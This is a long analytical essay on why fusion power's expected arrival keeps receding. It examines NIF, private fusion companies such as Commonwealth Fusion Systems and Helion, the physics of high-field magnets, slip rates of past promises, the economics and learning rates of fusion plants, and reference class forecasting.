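The 2016 reviewers said only that nobody knew whether NIF would succeed, and people who took their review as proof that it would fail were wrong. Bodner correctly identified instability and asymmetry as serious obstacles, but he was wrong to think that NIF could not overcome them. The 2016 judgement that has held up best is in Physics Today's *NIF quest hobbled from the start*, which blamed an "absurdly ambitious deadline" for overshadowing real progress. The missed deadline and a faulty simulation showed that Livermore had underestimated the problem, but neither was good evidence that it was unsolvable.

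But NIF had advantages that many late projects lack. The machine already existed, and its operators nearly doubled its shot rate between 2012 and 2016. They could change one feature of a target, measure the result and try again, and by 2019 they could estimate how far they were from ignition. Nobody can yet work this way on a laser power plant, because no facility combines an efficient laser, rapid firing, cheap targets and a chamber that survives the explosions.

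Before NIF achieved ignition, the National Academies judged that moving from NIF to an energy plant would be "a modest step" in target physics (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Academies recommend high priority*). That judgement did not cover the rest of the plant, and even the target's gain still has to rise from about 4 to between 30 and 100.

Granholm's date did not come from the ignition result either. The White House's ten-year plan dates from April 2022, eight months before the shot. In 2010, LIFE's planners had also put commercial power ten to twenty years away, so the expected wait had barely shortened in twelve years.

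Victor Gilinsky, the critic of that plan, also argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that fusion still had no equivalent of Enrico Fermi's 1942 pile, the first controlled fission chain reaction. A reader replied beneath the article that NIF's ignition shots were that equivalent. Fermi's pile needed almost no outside power to keep its reaction going, so engineers could develop it into a power reactor by making it bigger and hotter, and a nuclear power station was supplying a grid twelve years after his experiment. NIF's laser, by contrast, uses at least 35 times as much energy as its best shot has released, and it needs hours between shots. Even the reader who made this comparison expected the missing technologies to take half a century.

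## The view that private companies will deliver what governments did not

Governments paid for NIF and for every other machine that has come close to breakeven. Private companies now say they will build the first power plants, and will do it earlier than the dates in official plans. If they are right, much of fusion's delay came from the way governments organised the work, and past missed dates are a poor guide to what companies will do.

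### The companies' case

A small machine costs less than ITER and takes less time to build, so its builders can learn from it and start the next one sooner. A single owner can also change suppliers or drop a failing design more easily than ITER's members can. Investors can back many designs at once, while governments put most of their money into tokamaks and lasers. Some companies also have magnets strong enough to make a small tokamak worth building, which earlier programmes lacked.

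The field is varied. In February 2026, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) database listed 66 private fusion projects and 116 public ones, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur. Sustainability Online's *Global fusion industry saw record investment last year* reports that the Fusion Industry Association, the companies' trade body, counted six new companies and three withdrawals in the year to July.

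With so many companies, a plant could arrive early even if most of their dates are wrong. If twenty companies each had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64 per cent. But most of them plan to burn deuterium and tritium, so they all need durable walls and scarce tritium. Having twenty designs will not help much if nobody solves those problems.

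### What a stronger magnet buys

A superconductor carries current without resistance if it is cold enough and the magnetic field around it is not too strong. The niobium-tin in ITER's main coils works at up to about 12 tesla (the unit of magnetic field strength). High-temperature superconductors still have to be cooled, to around −250 °C in these magnets, but they can carry large currents at 20 tesla. Manufacturers produce them as a thin metal tape, which magnet makers wind into coils.

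The benefit follows from the fusion formula used earlier. Between about 10 and 20 keV, the power from each cubic metre of plasma rises roughly as the square of density times temperature, and so as the square of the plasma's pressure. A magnetic field exerts a pressure proportional to its strength squared, and the plasma's pressure can reach only a certain fraction of that, written β. Therefore

fusion power per cubic metre ∝ (n · T)² ∝ β² · B⁴

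Doubling the field B at the same β gives sixteen times as much power from each cubic metre, so a plasma with a sixteenth of the volume, or about 40 per cent as long in each direction, can produce the same total power. The plasma's pressure also rises fourfold, so it can reach the same triple product with a quarter of the confinement time. This helps because a small plasma tends to lose its heat faster.

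SPARC's magnetic field will be up to 12.2 tesla at the centre of the plasma, 2.3 times ITER's 5.3 tesla. At equal β, that would give SPARC 28 times as much power per cubic metre. SPARC should produce about 140 megawatts from 20 cubic metres, and ITER 500 megawatts from about 830, so the planned ratio is roughly 12. It is lower because SPARC's designers chose a lower β, which keeps the plasma further from instability.

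The new magnets make confinement easier, but their strong fields also create engineering problems. At 20 tesla, the magnetic pressure is about 1,600 atmospheres, which the coil's structure has to withstand. The IAEA's 2025 survey of the field, quoted in Rosatom's *Thermonuclear Fusion*, warns that these smaller machines face greater stresses and heat loads. A plasma with a sixteenth of the volume has about a sixth of the surface area, so at equal power each square metre of wall receives about six times as many neutrons and wears out faster.

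In September 2021, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) and MIT tested a large coil of this kind, which reached 20 tesla. The team later cut the power to see how the coil would fail, and MIT reported that a small part of it melted. The test used a single coil and no plasma, but it answered the main doubt about SPARC. Brandon Sorbom, the chief science officer of CFS, recalls in Shankland's article that reviewers with plasma expertise worried only about whether the company could build the magnets.

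CFS then had to make the magnets in quantity. Each of SPARC's 18 main magnets weighs 24 tons and is a stack of 16 steel plates with superconducting tape wound into a spiral groove, according to POWER. The turns of tape need no insulation because a steady current stays in the superconductor rather than flowing through the more resistive metal around it. CFS delivered the first magnet in December 2025 and had tested 13 by August 2026. An engineer who had feared that the magnets would vary told Shankland that they were basically the same.

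### SPARC and ARC

CFS grew out of MIT in 2018. In 2021 it expected to finish SPARC in 2025, and it now aims for net energy in 2027, according to Világgazdaság's *Nem elég az atom, már a Nap energiája is kell* (2026). GlobeNewswire's *Global Nuclear Fusion Energy Market Report 2026-2046* (2025), a market-research release, put SPARC at 60 per cent complete in September 2025. CFS's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, put it at about 80 per cent in July 2026. At that pace, SPARC would be finished in about May 2027, leaving seven months to get from first plasma to net energy by the end of that year. These percentages are rough, though, and final assembly could go faster or slower.

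Physicists from CFS and MIT published SPARC's design in the *Journal of Plasma Physics* in 2020. They predicted a Q of about 11 if the plasma holds its heat as well as the standard formula for tokamaks implies. If confinement is 30 per cent worse, they still expect a Q above 2. At a Q of 2, fusion would replace only 29 per cent of the energy the plasma loses, compared with 69 per cent at a Q of 11.

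TFTR's planners also expected breakeven and fell well short, but they were extrapolating from much smaller and cooler tokamaks. SPARC's designers can draw on results from TFTR, JET and dozens of later experiments. They also have two ways to reach breakeven, either by running the magnets at full strength with a less demanding kind of plasma or by using a weaker field with a plasma that stays hotter at its edge. Breakeven is therefore a much safer forecast for SPARC than it was for TFTR, though a Q of 11 is less certain.

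Even if SPARC reaches a Q of 11, it will leave most of a power plant untested. Its full-power pulses will last about ten seconds. It has no blanket to breed tritium and no generator, and it will not run long enough to show how its walls would age. ARC, the plant CFS plans for Chesterfield County, Virginia, would need to breed tritium and have durable walls while delivering 400 megawatts of net electricity continuously.

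In June 2026 CFS announced five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's plasma, which it said "confirm the key physics". Confirming a design takes results from a machine, because peer reviewers can check only the reasoning behind it. CFS has made more progress commercially. It has raised $4 billion and in April 2026 applied to connect ARC to the largest American electricity market. Google and the energy company Eni, both investors in CFS, have agreed to buy more than half of ARC's output, according to Power Magazine.

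When Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) started in 2018, its founders and MIT spoke of putting fusion power on the grid within 15 years, or by about 2033. The company still says the early 2030s. Target dates in fusion rarely move so little in eight years, but CFS has kept this one partly by using up spare time in its schedule. SPARC, its demonstration machine, has slipped by about two years and will have taken about six years to build if it is finished in 2027. If ARC, its larger and more complicated power plant, also took six years, starting in 2027, it would open in 2033. ARC was still going through the permit process in July 2026.

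### Helion's contract

Helion, based in Washington state, fires two rings of plasma into each other and squeezes them with magnets. As the hot plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field and drives a current in the coils, so the machine would generate electricity without steam. If the machine recovered nearly all the energy it put in, it could produce net electricity with a Q below 1, as Wurzel and Hsu's calculation allows.

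In 2021 Helion said that Polaris, its seventh machine, would demonstrate net electricity in 2024. Polaris has not done so. In 2023 Helion signed a contract to supply Microsoft with at least 50 megawatts from 2028, although the announcement allowed a year to reach full output. Helion began building the plant, called Orion, in 2025, before its prototype had shown that the method works. Neuhauser reported that by September 2026 the company was hedging on the 2028 date.

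According to Világgazdaság, the contract is legally binding, and Helion could owe penalties to Microsoft and to Constellation, which handles transmission. This makes the date more serious than a forecast by a government laboratory, whose scientists face no direct penalty if they are wrong. But a penalty is strong evidence of confidence only if it is large compared with what Helion gains from the contract. A famous customer helps attract investors, and Helion's latest funding round valued it at $15.5 billion.

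In February 2026 Helion announced that its Polaris machine had produced measurable fusion from deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million °C. Techniques de l'Ingénieur reports that, according to the French nuclear energy society, no company had previously obtained and used tritium for fusion. The society's claim is about the fuel, not the machine's performance, and the article names no outside laboratory that checked the temperature.

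The reported temperature, if correct, is about 13 keV, which is hot enough for a power plant that burns deuterium and tritium. Nobody can calculate a triple product or a gain from it without the density and confinement time. "Measurable" fusion could also mean a tiny amount, while publicly funded tokamaks produced megawatts in the 1990s. Helion intends to run its plants on deuterium and helium-3, which need a higher temperature. The February result is progress for Helion, but it is weak evidence that the company will produce electricity in 2028.

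### Stellarators and a stock-market listing

Some companies are trying to build power plants that draw on the recent success of the Wendelstein 7-X stellarator. Type One Energy has completed the first formal design review of a 350-megawatt stellarator and is working with the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, to reuse the site of a closed coal plant.

Proxima Fusion, in Munich, plans to build a demonstration stellarator called Alpha and then a power plant called Stellaris. In October 2026 it signed a memorandum with the Japanese manufacturer Fujikura to consider making superconducting tape in Germany, according to Forbes BiH's *Počela trka za izgradnju prve fuzione elektrane u svijetu*. Proxima wants to produce 5,000 kilometres of tape a year by 2030. At that rate, the factory would take four years to supply Alpha, which needs about 20,000 kilometres, and eight more to supply Stellaris,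 which needs another 40,000. Proxima could buy tape elsewhere or expand the factory, but a tape shortage could delay it even if its physics is sound.

In July 2026, General Fusion, a Canadian company that compresses plasma mechanically, became the first fusion company to trade on a stock exchange. Marshall (2026) notes in *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* that fusion remains unproven at commercial scale. A listing may still help forecasters, because public companies have to disclose more about their finances and risks.

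### Promises that have come due

The table lists some of the best-known company promises whose dates have passed. Where the goal is still unmet, the slip rate is a minimum, as in the earlier table of public forecasts.

| Company | Year of promise | Goal | Promised date | Outcome | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 2014 | Prototype reactor | 2019 | Project abandoned | None |
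| Tokamak Energy | 2017 | Plasma at 100 million °C | 2018 | Reached in 2022 | 0.8 |
| CFS | 2018 | Large high-field magnet | 2021 | Tested in 2021 | 0 |
| TAE Technologies | 2019 | Commercial fusion | About 2024 | No plant | At least 0.29 |
| CFS | 2021 | SPARC finished | 2025 | 80% complete in July 2026 | At least 0.2 |
| General Fusion | 2021 | Demonstration plant in England | 2025 | Not built | At least 0.2 |
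| Helion | 2021 | Net electricity from Polaris | 2024 | Not achieved | At least 0.4 |

CFS met its magnet deadline, and Tokamak Energy reached its temperature target four years late. Nobody has met a deadline for net energy or electricity. The companies have therefore done best on single components and plasma conditions, as the public programmes did.

The minimum slip rates are lower than those for public forecasts of a power plant, which range from 0.48 to 0.72. Much of the difference comes from the age of the promises. A minimum slip rate is zero on the day a promise falls due and rises each year the promise goes unmet, so recent promises look better than old ones.

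It is fairer to compare the projects at the same age. Five years after the ITER treaty, ITER's planned start had slipped three years, or 0.6 years for each year that passed. Five years after CFS gave 2025 as the date for SPARC, the likely date had slipped about two years, or 0.4 years per year. SPARC has done somewhat better, as its supporters would expect from a smaller machine with one owner.

Governments have also built large tokamaks roughly on time. TFTR was due to start in 1981 under the 1976 American plan, and Princeton started it in December 1982, a slip rate of about 0.17. Europe built JET in about five years. In both projects one organisation was responsible for the machine and placed the orders, as CFS does. CFS's speed may therefore come more from having one organisation in charge than from private ownership.

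### What the investment is evidence of

The IAEA's *World Fusion Outlook 2026*, published in November 2026, includes an analysis of 92 private companies by the investment firm FusionX. FusionX found that they have attracted $21.9 billion in committed capital, more than 90 per cent of it in the past five years, according to Petronotícias' *AGÊNCIA INTERNACIONAL DE ENERGIA ATÔMICA VÊ AVANÇOS NA FUSÃO NUCLEAR*. The IAEA counts 26 planned fusion plants, with target dates from the early 2030s to the 2050s. Fusion Energy Insights' *The unprecedented transformation of the fusion sector* reports that the Outlook's 2024 edition analysed 20 plant concepts.

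The industry association's total is lower, at $14.24 billion over six years, because it surveyed only 56 companies (World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026)). In both counts, most of the money is recent. A company that has had serious funding for only five years has not had time to succeed or to fail in the way public programmes did.

FusionX estimates that the industry may need another $80 billion of private capital over the next 20 years to reach commercial use. Investors would have to provide an average of $4 billion a year, close to the record $4.48 billion that companies raised in the year to July 2026. Today's investment depends partly on technology companies' demand for electricity. If that demand weakened, private programmes could run short of money, as the American public programme did when oil became cheap.

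Private investment is also a poor guide to when fusion power will arrive, because investors can put billions of dollars into companies they expect to fail. If a working plant would return fifty times an investor's stake, the investment is profitable on average at any chance of success above 2 per cent.

Company forecasts are more directly biased because the people making them are trying to raise money. In the association's 2026 survey, 71 per cent of companies expected a fusion plant to supply a grid "by the 2030s". Tomorrow's World Today's *Nuclear Fusion Industry Raises Nearly $4.5 Billion in 2026* reports that 67 per cent in the same survey called funding their biggest short-term challenge. A company that predicted electricity in 2060 would struggle to raise money. Public laboratories have a similar incentive when they ask for budgets, but they publish more of the results that outsiders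 need to check their claims.

In 2019 Daniel Jassby, a former Princeton physicist, objected that companies kept promising power in five to ten years although almost none of them appeared to have produced any fusion reactions. He called this "voodoo fusion". Helion's tritium result has since resolved part of his objection, and CFS has published its designs in detail. But CFS has not yet run its SPARC tokamak, and most of the private machines that have run perform far below the best tokamaks.

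### How much the companies owe to governments

CFS begins its account of its prospects with decades of experience on tokamaks, nearly all of which governments paid for. MIT ran a series of compact high-field tokamaks with federal money before CFS existed. Proxima and Type One rely on stellarator results from Wendelstein 7-X. If SPARC succeeds, it will show that a company could take the last steps to breakeven faster than ITER, but not that companies could have done the earlier work.

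Companies could reasonably reply that new industries usually develop this way, with governments paying for research that no investor would fund and firms turning it into products. On that view, the public programmes did not fail, and fusion is only now reaching the stage where private firms can help most.

Most fusion funding is still public, however. Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026) identified about €20 billion of funding in China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States between 2022 and 2025, about 78 per cent of it public. The total includes money that governments had promised but not necessarily spent.

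Some governments now try to combine public money with private management. The American milestone programme, for example, committed $46 million to eight companies and ties its payments to agreed technical results. This lets officials stop paying a company that fails, without having to choose one design for the whole country.

The European Commission's first fusion strategy, published in December 2026, proposes two public test facilities, one for magnetic and one for laser fusion, to reduce the risks of the first power plants. Interested member states would pay for them and run them with industry. The Commission hopes to have both working by the early 2030s, according to dpa-AFX's *European Commission Presents EU Path To Accelerate Development Of Fusion Energy*. CFS plans to have ARC on the grid at about the same time, so if both schedules held, its engineers would have to settle ARC's design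 before either facility had produced results.

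## The view that a working fusion plant will not pay

A company that connects a fusion plant to a grid in the 2030s will still have to sell the electricity. Some critics think fusion's payoff could keep receding even after engineers have met every technical goal, because customers will compare the price of fusion power with that of other sources, some of which are getting cheaper.

### Lidsky's conclusion

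Lawrence Lidsky, the MIT engineer who warned about neutron damage, also had doubts about cost. In 1983 he wrote, "Even if the fusion program produces a reactor, no one will want it." His economic argument began with power density, the power a reactor produces per unit of volume. *The Promise of Fusion Energy* (1993), published in Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter that opposed fusion spending, reports that he thought a fusion reactor might have to be ten times larger than a fission reactor with the same output. It would be far more expensive to build but produce no more electricity to sell. He added that utilities would rather own several small plants than depend on one large, unreliable one.

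Stacey, who defended fusion against Lidsky in 1999, accepted the factor of ten for the volume that produces the power. He replied that this volume is nearly empty, so its size is a poor guide to cost. In a fission plant, the turbines, buildings and other equipment outside the reactor usually cost more than the reactor, and a fusion plant would need much the same equipment. Fusion fuel would also be cheaper. Yet Stacey projected that fusion electricity in the middle of this century would cost about 25 per cent more than coal, 50 per cent more than advanced fission and twice as much as gas. Those figures included no carbon tax and no credit for easier waste disposal. He therefore shared Lidsky's view that fusion would cost more than fission, but disagreed about how much that mattered.

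Fusion researchers had already accepted that a reactor must compete on price. ESECOM, a committee formed in 1985 to assess the safety and economics of magnetic fusion, wrote that fusion systems must be attractive compared with other energy sources available at the same time. Whether fusion plants can compete is still an open question. MIT News' *MIT researchers tackle the economic realities of fusion power* (2026) describes a new framework for working out what would make them commercially viable.

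### What sets the price

The owner of a fusion plant would spend most of the money before selling any electricity. The price therefore depends mainly on what the plant cost to build, the interest on that money, and how much of the time the plant runs:

price per megawatt-hour = (capital cost × yearly charge) ÷ (8.76 × availability) + running costs

Capital cost here is the cost of building one kilowatt of capacity. The yearly charge is the fraction of that cost that the owner must pay back each year, including interest. One kilowatt of capacity running continuously produces 8.76 megawatt-hours a year.

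Live in the Future, a technology website, assumes that ARC, the 400-megawatt plant planned by Commonwealth Fusion Systems, will cost $5 billion to $10 billion, or $12,500 to $25,000 per kilowatt. It estimates an electricity price of $76 to $132 per megawatt-hour, including $20 for running costs. But it divides the construction cost by 30 years of output, which assumes the builders pay no interest on the money they borrow.

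At 7 per cent interest over 30 years, the yearly charge is 8.06 per cent of the capital cost, so a plant that cost $12,500 per kilowatt must earn $1,007 per kilowatt each year to cover it. If the plant runs 85 per cent of the time, it produces 7.45 megawatt-hours per kilowatt a year. Each megawatt-hour must therefore sell for $155, made up of $135 for capital and $20 for running costs. That is about double the website's lower figure. The table shows how the price changes with each assumption.

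| Capital cost per kilowatt | Interest rate | Availability | Price per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,500 | 0% | 85% | $76 |
| $12,500 | 4% | 85% | $117 |
| $12,500 | 7% | 85% | $155 |
| $12,500 | 7% | 50% | $250 |
| $25,000 | 7% | 85% | $291 |
| $2,800 | 7% | 85% | $50 |

Availability could easily fall below 85 per cent, since neutrons wear out the walls and robots have to replace them. The calculation also leaves out the interest that builds up during construction, which would be substantial for a plant that took six years to build.

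For comparison, Live in the Future gives $45 to $60 for large solar farms with four hours of battery storage, $40 to $65 for gas, and about $100 for the two newest American fission reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia. It lists offshore wind as the main source that might cost as much as its upper estimate for fusion. These are rough figures from a secondary source, and the cost of ARC is a guess until somebody builds it, but small corrections would not make fusion as cheap as solar. At 7 per cent interest and 85 per cent availability, a fusion plant could sell power at $60 only if it cost about $3,700 per kilowatt to build, less than a third of the lower estimate for ARC.

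### How fast the cost could fall

The first plant of any kind is usually expensive, and investors in fusion are counting on later ones to be cheaper. Economists measure this with a learning rate (also called an experience rate), the percentage by which cost falls each time the total capacity ever built doubles. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, the second plant costs 80 per cent as much as the first, the fourth 64 per cent and the eighth 51 per cent.

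Recent research suggests that fusion's learning rate will be much lower than that. Tang, Noll and colleagues conclude in *Nuclear energy*, a summary of their 2026 article in Nature Energy, that magnetic and laser fusion are unlikely to become competitive because their expected learning rates are low. They advise governments not to make fusion central to their clean energy plans unless different kinds of design emerge. Live in the Future's *Fusion Power Needs 34 Capacity Doublings to Halve Its Cost* reports their range for the learning rate as 2 to 8 per cent, compared with the 8 to 20 per cent that investors and energy modellers had assumed. The next table shows how much the difference matters, assuming all plants are the same size.

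| Learning rate | Plants built before the cost halves | Cost of the 1,000th plant, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 21 billion | 82% |
| 8% | About 320 | 44% |
| 20% | About 9 | 11% |

At a learning rate of 2 per cent, the cost would in practice never halve. To bring the $155 plant down to $60, the industry would have to build about 44 plants at a rate of 20 per cent, or 25,000 at 8 per cent. Those 25,000 plants would have about 27 times the capacity of all the fission reactors now operating.

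Builders of large, complex plants tend to learn slowly because they get so little practice. A solar manufacturer makes panels in huge numbers and can try an improvement on the next batch, but a power plant takes years to build, and many of its builders may have moved to other jobs by the time the next one starts. Each site also needs its own foundations and permits. If the turbines and other conventional equipment make up more than half the cost, as Stacey's comparison with fission implies, halving the cost of the reactor would cut the total by less than a quarter.

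Builders make some fusion components many times, such as magnets and ITER's sector modules, which crews now assemble much faster than they did at first. This saves time but does not show how the price of a whole plant would fall.

Lingxi Tang, lead author of the learning-rate research, is quoted in IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost* as saying that the research was the first to give an evidence-backed range for fusion's learning rate. That evidence must come from other technologies, because no fusion plant has a cost history. The evidence is still a better basis for a forecast than the higher learning rates, which Tang considers outside a sensible range.

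### A price target that moves

Fusion's competitors have changed since its supporters first compared prices. In 1999, Stacey compared fusion with coal, gas and fission. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News had already proposed solar cells as the better investment in 1993, when few people expected them to supply much electricity.

In 2025 the world's solar capacity grew by 510 gigawatts to 2,383 gigawatts, while fission capacity fell slightly to 369 gigawatts, according to *Güneş ve rüzgâr enerjisi küresel elektrik üretiminde nükleeri geride bıraktı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ about the World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026. At that pace solar capacity doubles about every three years. According to Live in the Future, solar needed three doublings to halve its cost, so if both trends continued, the cost would halve again in about nine years. Growth that fast probably can't last,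 and land and labour will not get cheaper as quickly as panels. Even so, comparing a fusion plant of the 2030s with the solar prices of 2026 probably sets the plant too easy a target.

Suppose fusion electricity starts at three times the price of a rival source and gets 5 per cent cheaper every year. If the rival's price stays the same, fusion matches it in about 21 years. If the rival's price falls by 3 per cent a year, fusion takes about 53 years to match it, and if the rival's price also falls by 5 per cent a year, fusion never does.

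A forecaster who ignored the rival's progress would see the familiar pattern of a receding date. In the 3 per cent case, the forecast would start at 21 years and still be 17 years a decade later, a slip rate of 0.6. In general,

slip rate ≈ yearly fall in the rival's price ÷ yearly fall in fusion's price

On this view, the date when fusion pays keeps receding even though fusion improves every year and nothing goes wrong with the machines. Plants also get cheaper only as more are sold, so someone must buy the early ones at above-market prices.

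### How much electricity fusion might supply

Mantilla (2024) used a model from EUROfusion, the European research consortium, to test 25 scenarios for the future use of fusion power. The model divides the world into 17 regions and covers more than a thousand energy technologies. The scenarios varied fusion's cost, its starting date, how fast companies could build plants, and the limits on wind and solar power. In every scenario, fusion entered the market soon after it became available. Mantilla reports in a related abstract that, with an early start and rapid construction, fusion supplied up to 22 per cent of the world's electricity by 2100.

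Construction speed affected fusion's share the most, followed by the starting date. Mantilla linked construction speed to the supply of tritium for starting new plants, so the fuel problem is also an economic one. If a large plant with a breeding ratio of 1.01 takes about 15 years to produce enough tritium to start another, the number of plants can double only about once every 15 years. Growing from one plant to roughly a thousand would take ten doublings, or about 150 years.

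Earlier runs of the European model gave quite different results. In a 2012 run, fusion's share in 2100 was 36 per cent, more than any other technology's, according to IFPiLM, a Polish fusion institute. Another set of scenarios, by Cabal, in which the first commercial plants start in 2050, gave 10 to 14 per cent. Because the results vary this much, they are more useful for identifying what fusion's share depends on than for predicting how large it will be.

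A 2024 study from the MIT Energy Initiative shows more directly what plants would have to cost. The International Atomic Energy Agency used an adapted version the following year, according to Witkowski (2025), in *MITEI fusion study informs International Atomic Energy Agency's "World Fusion Outlook 2025"*. If plants cost $2,800 per kilowatt in 2050, fusion could supply up to half of the world's electricity by 2100, but at $11,300 its share would be about 10 per cent, Green Building Africa reports. Rosatom notes that the researchers assumed these costs because future costs are hard to determine. The study therefore can't show whether anyone can build a cheap plant. Even the lower estimate for ARC is above the study's most expensive case, though ARC would be a first plant and the study's figures are for 2050.

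### What firm power is worth

Supporters of fusion object to comparing average prices, because electricity is worth more at some times than at others. Solar farms produce most around midday, which pushes the price down when they have most to sell. A firm plant, which can run in any weather, also earns money when power is scarce. If electricity sold for $20 per megawatt-hour during eight sunny hours and $90 for the rest of the day, a plant running steadily would earn an average of $67, while a solar farm without batteries would earn $20. Four hours of storage would let the solar farm sell power in the evening but would not supply a city through a dark, windless week.

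The MIT study supports this reply. By the formula above, a plant costing $11,300 per kilowatt would have to charge about $142 per megawatt-hour, well above today's price for solar with storage, yet fusion gets a tenth of the market in the study. The study is about a grid with low carbon emissions, where gas plants cannot cheaply fill every gap in supply. Some of fusion's share may also come from plants that get cheaper after 2050. But fission plants offer firm power too, and a fusion plant that often broke down would lose much of that advantage.

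There is less evidence that data centres have made firm power more valuable. The contracts Google and Microsoft have signed for fusion electricity show that they want it, but not that they would pay $155, and a buyer that pays only on delivery risks little by signing. Data-centre owners who need power before the 2030s will also have to get it from other sources, which will still be competing with fusion when the first plants open.

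Companies also expect to build plants far more cheaply than these estimates, by making small reactors in factories or, in Helion's case, by doing without steam turbines. On present evidence this is the weakest of the three replies, because nobody has built a fusion power plant. Tang and colleagues don't rule it out, since their conclusion covers only the dominant magnetic and laser designs. The cost of a small machine might fall much faster if a factory could make hundreds of them. But the companies with the best chance of cutting costs this way generally have the most physics left to work out.

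## Where the explanations part, and what one case can tell a forecaster

It is hard to distinguish between the explanations for fusion's delay using past evidence, because the same programmes ran short of money, neglected materials and concentrated on tokamaks. The explanations differ more in their predictions. For each one, the table gives a result to expect if it is right, and roughly when that result should be known.

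| View | Expected result | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Money was the limit | The best-funded programmes keep their dates better than the rest | About 2030 |
| The hardest problems lie outside the plasma | ARC's date keeps slipping after SPARC passes a gain of 1 | 2028 to 2033 |
| The field chose the tokamak too early | Another magnetic design reaches a gain of 1 at lower cost | Mid-2030s |
| ITER's organisation caused its delay | SPARC slips less than ITER had at the same age | 2027 to 2029 |
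| Ignition in 2022 was the turning point | Plant dates set around 2022 stay where they are | 2030 |
| Companies will deliver first | A company supplies a grid before any government plant does | Early 2030s to 2040 |
| A working plant will not pay | Nobody orders a second plant without a subsidy | About 2040 |

### What the results would show

SPARC should give the first result. Brandon Sorbom of Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) expects to switch it on in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026). A gain above 1 would settle little by itself, since even Lidsky thought physicists might well ignite the fuel. A forecaster would learn more from whether ARC, the power plant that follows, keeps to its date in the early 2030s. Once SPARC works, that date should hold if the plasma was the main obstacle, but keep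 slipping if the obstacle is walls and tritium. CFS has already ordered the tape for ARC's magnets and could receive the first of it within one to two years, so a magnet shortage is less likely to be the reason for any delay.

SPARC has so far slipped less than ITER had at the same age, but if it did not start until 2029, it would have slipped four years in eight, the same as ITER eight years after its treaty. That would suggest that first-of-a-kind machines run late whoever builds them. ITER's dates will test whether its change of management has helped. Юрьева reports in *Лихачев оценил готовность реакторного комплекса ИТЭР в 85%* that in November 2026 the head of Rosatom, Russia's nuclear corporation, still expected ITER's first experimental results in 2034. If ITER still expects them that year once the vessel has been welded, poor management will look like a better explanation for its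 past delays than shared ownership.

The money view is easier to test now than it has been for decades. Fusion companies raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”*, relaying a Financial Times report. If the best-funded companies still miss their dates, that will count against this view, unless its supporters said in advance that a specific larger sum was needed. Meeting those dates would not be conclusive support, because investors prefer companies that already have good results.

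Helion has the earliest target date for selling electricity, but its result will be hard to interpret. The company hedged in September 2026 but was still aiming in October to supply Microsoft by 2028, according to UA.News' *Helion receives $175M for semiconductors and $50M in investment*. Helion is private, well funded and not building a tokamak, so success would support three explanations at once.

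Fusion could fail for a reason that none of these explanations covers. Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, said that power electronics lose 5 to 10 per cent of the electricity passing through them, and that halving this loss could double a fusion system's output. If so, the surplus is only about 2.5 to 5 per cent of the electricity circulating in the machine, and a small inefficiency could wipe it out. The better electronics will not be ready when Helion's first plant starts. Proxima's Alpha stellarator would be a clearer test of the explanation based on the early choice of the tokamak. If Alpha has to wait for the planned German tape factory, it will not produce a result before the mid-2030s.

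Two well-informed people disagree about whether fusion's delay is ending. Sorbom expects ARC to supply the grid in the early 2030s, while Alain Becoulet, ITER's chief scientist, rules out any grid connection within five to ten years, as Antena 3 reports. Both have an interest in the answer, but if ARC opens on time, Becoulet will have been wrong. Anyone could run an easier test in 2030 by repeating the survey of Takeda and colleagues. Writers should then put the first plant about 10 years away if the field has kept to schedule since 2022, or still about 18 years away if the slip rate has gone back to 1.

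### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations are compatible. Governments that spent too little on fusion also did not fund the neutron source, so a lack of money made the materials problem worse. A falling budget also helped close the large American mirror machine, which increased the field's dependence on the tokamak. Doubts about the price of fusion electricity fit any explanation for the delay, because they concern what happens after a plant works.

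Only the stronger claims conflict. If full funding would have produced a demonstration reactor in 1998, materials could not have held every programme back until the middle of this century. And if nobody knows how to build a reactor wall that lasts, the engineering that remains after ignition cannot all be routine.

The tests are also harder to interpret when several causes act at once. For instance, if work on the wall takes longer than work on the plasma, extra money for the plasma work will not bring a plant any sooner, and a forecaster might wrongly conclude that this work was never short of money. The tests can show what limits fusion now, but they are weaker evidence about what limited it in 1985.

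### The outside view and a class of one

Somebody judging another programme today cannot wait for these results. The usual way to learn from past cases is reference class forecasting, which grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They contrasted an inside view, in which planners add up the steps of their own project, with an outside view, in which they look at how similar projects turned out. People who take the inside view tend to underestimate time and cost even when they know most similar projects ran late.

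Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, helped to develop the method from data on how badly planners had forecast demand for public works. The American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005 (Flyvbjerg 2006, *From Nobel Prize to project management*). A planner collects finished projects of the same kind, measures how far each one missed its forecast, and uses the spread to correct the new forecast. Suppose a city finds 50 earlier metro lines, of which half opened at least three years late and a fifth at least six years late. If the city wants an 80 per cent chance of opening its own line by the date it promises, it should add six years to its engineers' estimate.

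Fusion cannot replace those 50 metro lines. One case cannot show how much delays vary, and fusion is unfinished, so its final delay is unknown. Relying on fusion alone also resembles the habit that the outside view is meant to correct. *The outside view* cites Lovallo and colleagues (2012), who studied private equity decisions and found that an outside view performed better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. Fusion is one of the most familiar analogies for anyone thinking about distant technical goals.

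Fusion is familiar largely because it is late. If 100 ambitious programmes had begun in the 1950s and the goals of 5 had kept receding, people would joke about those 5 and forget that anyone had ever doubted the others. A forecaster who picked a famous late programme as a guide would find a receding goal every time, although the true rate would be 1 in 20. Turchi recalls the same thirty-year joke about electric propulsion, but few people repeat it now that the engines work.

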